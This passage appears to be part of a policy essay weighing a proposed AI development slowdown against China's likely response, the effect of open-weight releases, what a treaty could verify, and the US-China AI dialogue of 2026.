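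This doesn't show that China would reject a mutual slowdown. The Chinese complaints were mainly about Amodei's request, in the same essay, that Washington keep chips from China. The US government hasn't offered a mutual slowdown either. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Trump called the push to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" on 14 September, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Premise 3 is therefore untested. China has reasons to welcome a slowdown by the leader, but fewer reasons to slow down itself while it is behind.

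#### What open weights add

Published weights strengthen the argument in one way. If slowing down is meant to give defenders time before criminals get a dangerous ability, a Chinese open release of a model with that ability ends that time for everyone, even if China is still well behind overall.

Open weights also weaken Amodei's argument in one respect. If Moonshot overtook Anthropic and published the weights, Anthropic could download them the same day, study the model and run it on far more chips. A Chinese lead would last only if Chinese companies stopped publishing, so Amodei's argument also depends on the assumption that they would. That is plausible, since Alibaba has closed its newest flagship and the Chinese government is preparing controls. But a country that had slowed down could watch for this change as an early warning and speed up again.

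### What an agreement could verify

A treaty banning possession of Kimi K3 would depend on voluntary compliance, because inspectors could not find every copy. An agreement would therefore have to cover what developers do before weights become public.

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector could check | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Number of chips, electricity use, records of what ran on them | Runs split between sites or disguised as customer service |
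| Publishing weights | Public download sites, within hours | Private transfers; copies made before anyone reacts |
| Testing before release | Evaluators' reports and logs | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Possession or fine-tuning of public weights | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7,500 H100s for three months. Including servers and cooling, they use 10 to 15 megawatts, which is hard to hide but common among data centres. From outside, an inspector could tell that the building was in use, but not whether its chips were training a model or running one for customers.

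Changes in training will make this harder. Qian cites an estimate that by late 2026 post-training will take 55% of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use on models, up from 5% in early 2024. Much of post-training consists of a model attempting tasks, which resembles ordinary use, so inspectors would need records from inside the company. Amodei's embedded evaluators could supply them, and Anthropic has begun working with some, but a Chinese equivalent would need evaluators whom both governments trust.

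A ban on publishing is easy to monitor, but a violation can't be undone. It would be more useful for developers to give notice and share test results some weeks before a release. MOFCOM's proposed registration of first releases could provide that notice on the Chinese side, though China designed it to control exports and hasn't offered to share the records.

### Talks between governments

After the summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", while China's State Council calls it AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

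The announcement left the details open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who will be at each end of the line. Open models make both questions harder. If an agent based on K3 attacks an American power company from a rented server in Brazil, Moonshot has no logs and the Chinese government may know nothing about it. Beijing could still use the channel to deny responsibility, but Washington would have little means of checking.

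Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The United States had released its rule on remote access to chips three days earlier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

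Such talks can easily miss their purpose. At an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models among the questions the new dialogue has to settle, along with chip controls and Chinese access to American models.

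Other countries have had little part in these talks. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) warns that they could lose influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is still only a proposal, and Britain plans to pursue it when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Moonshot could disclose risks and accept checks before publishing a model, but human oversight of a downloaded copy would depend on whoever runs it.

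Trump and Xi are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.
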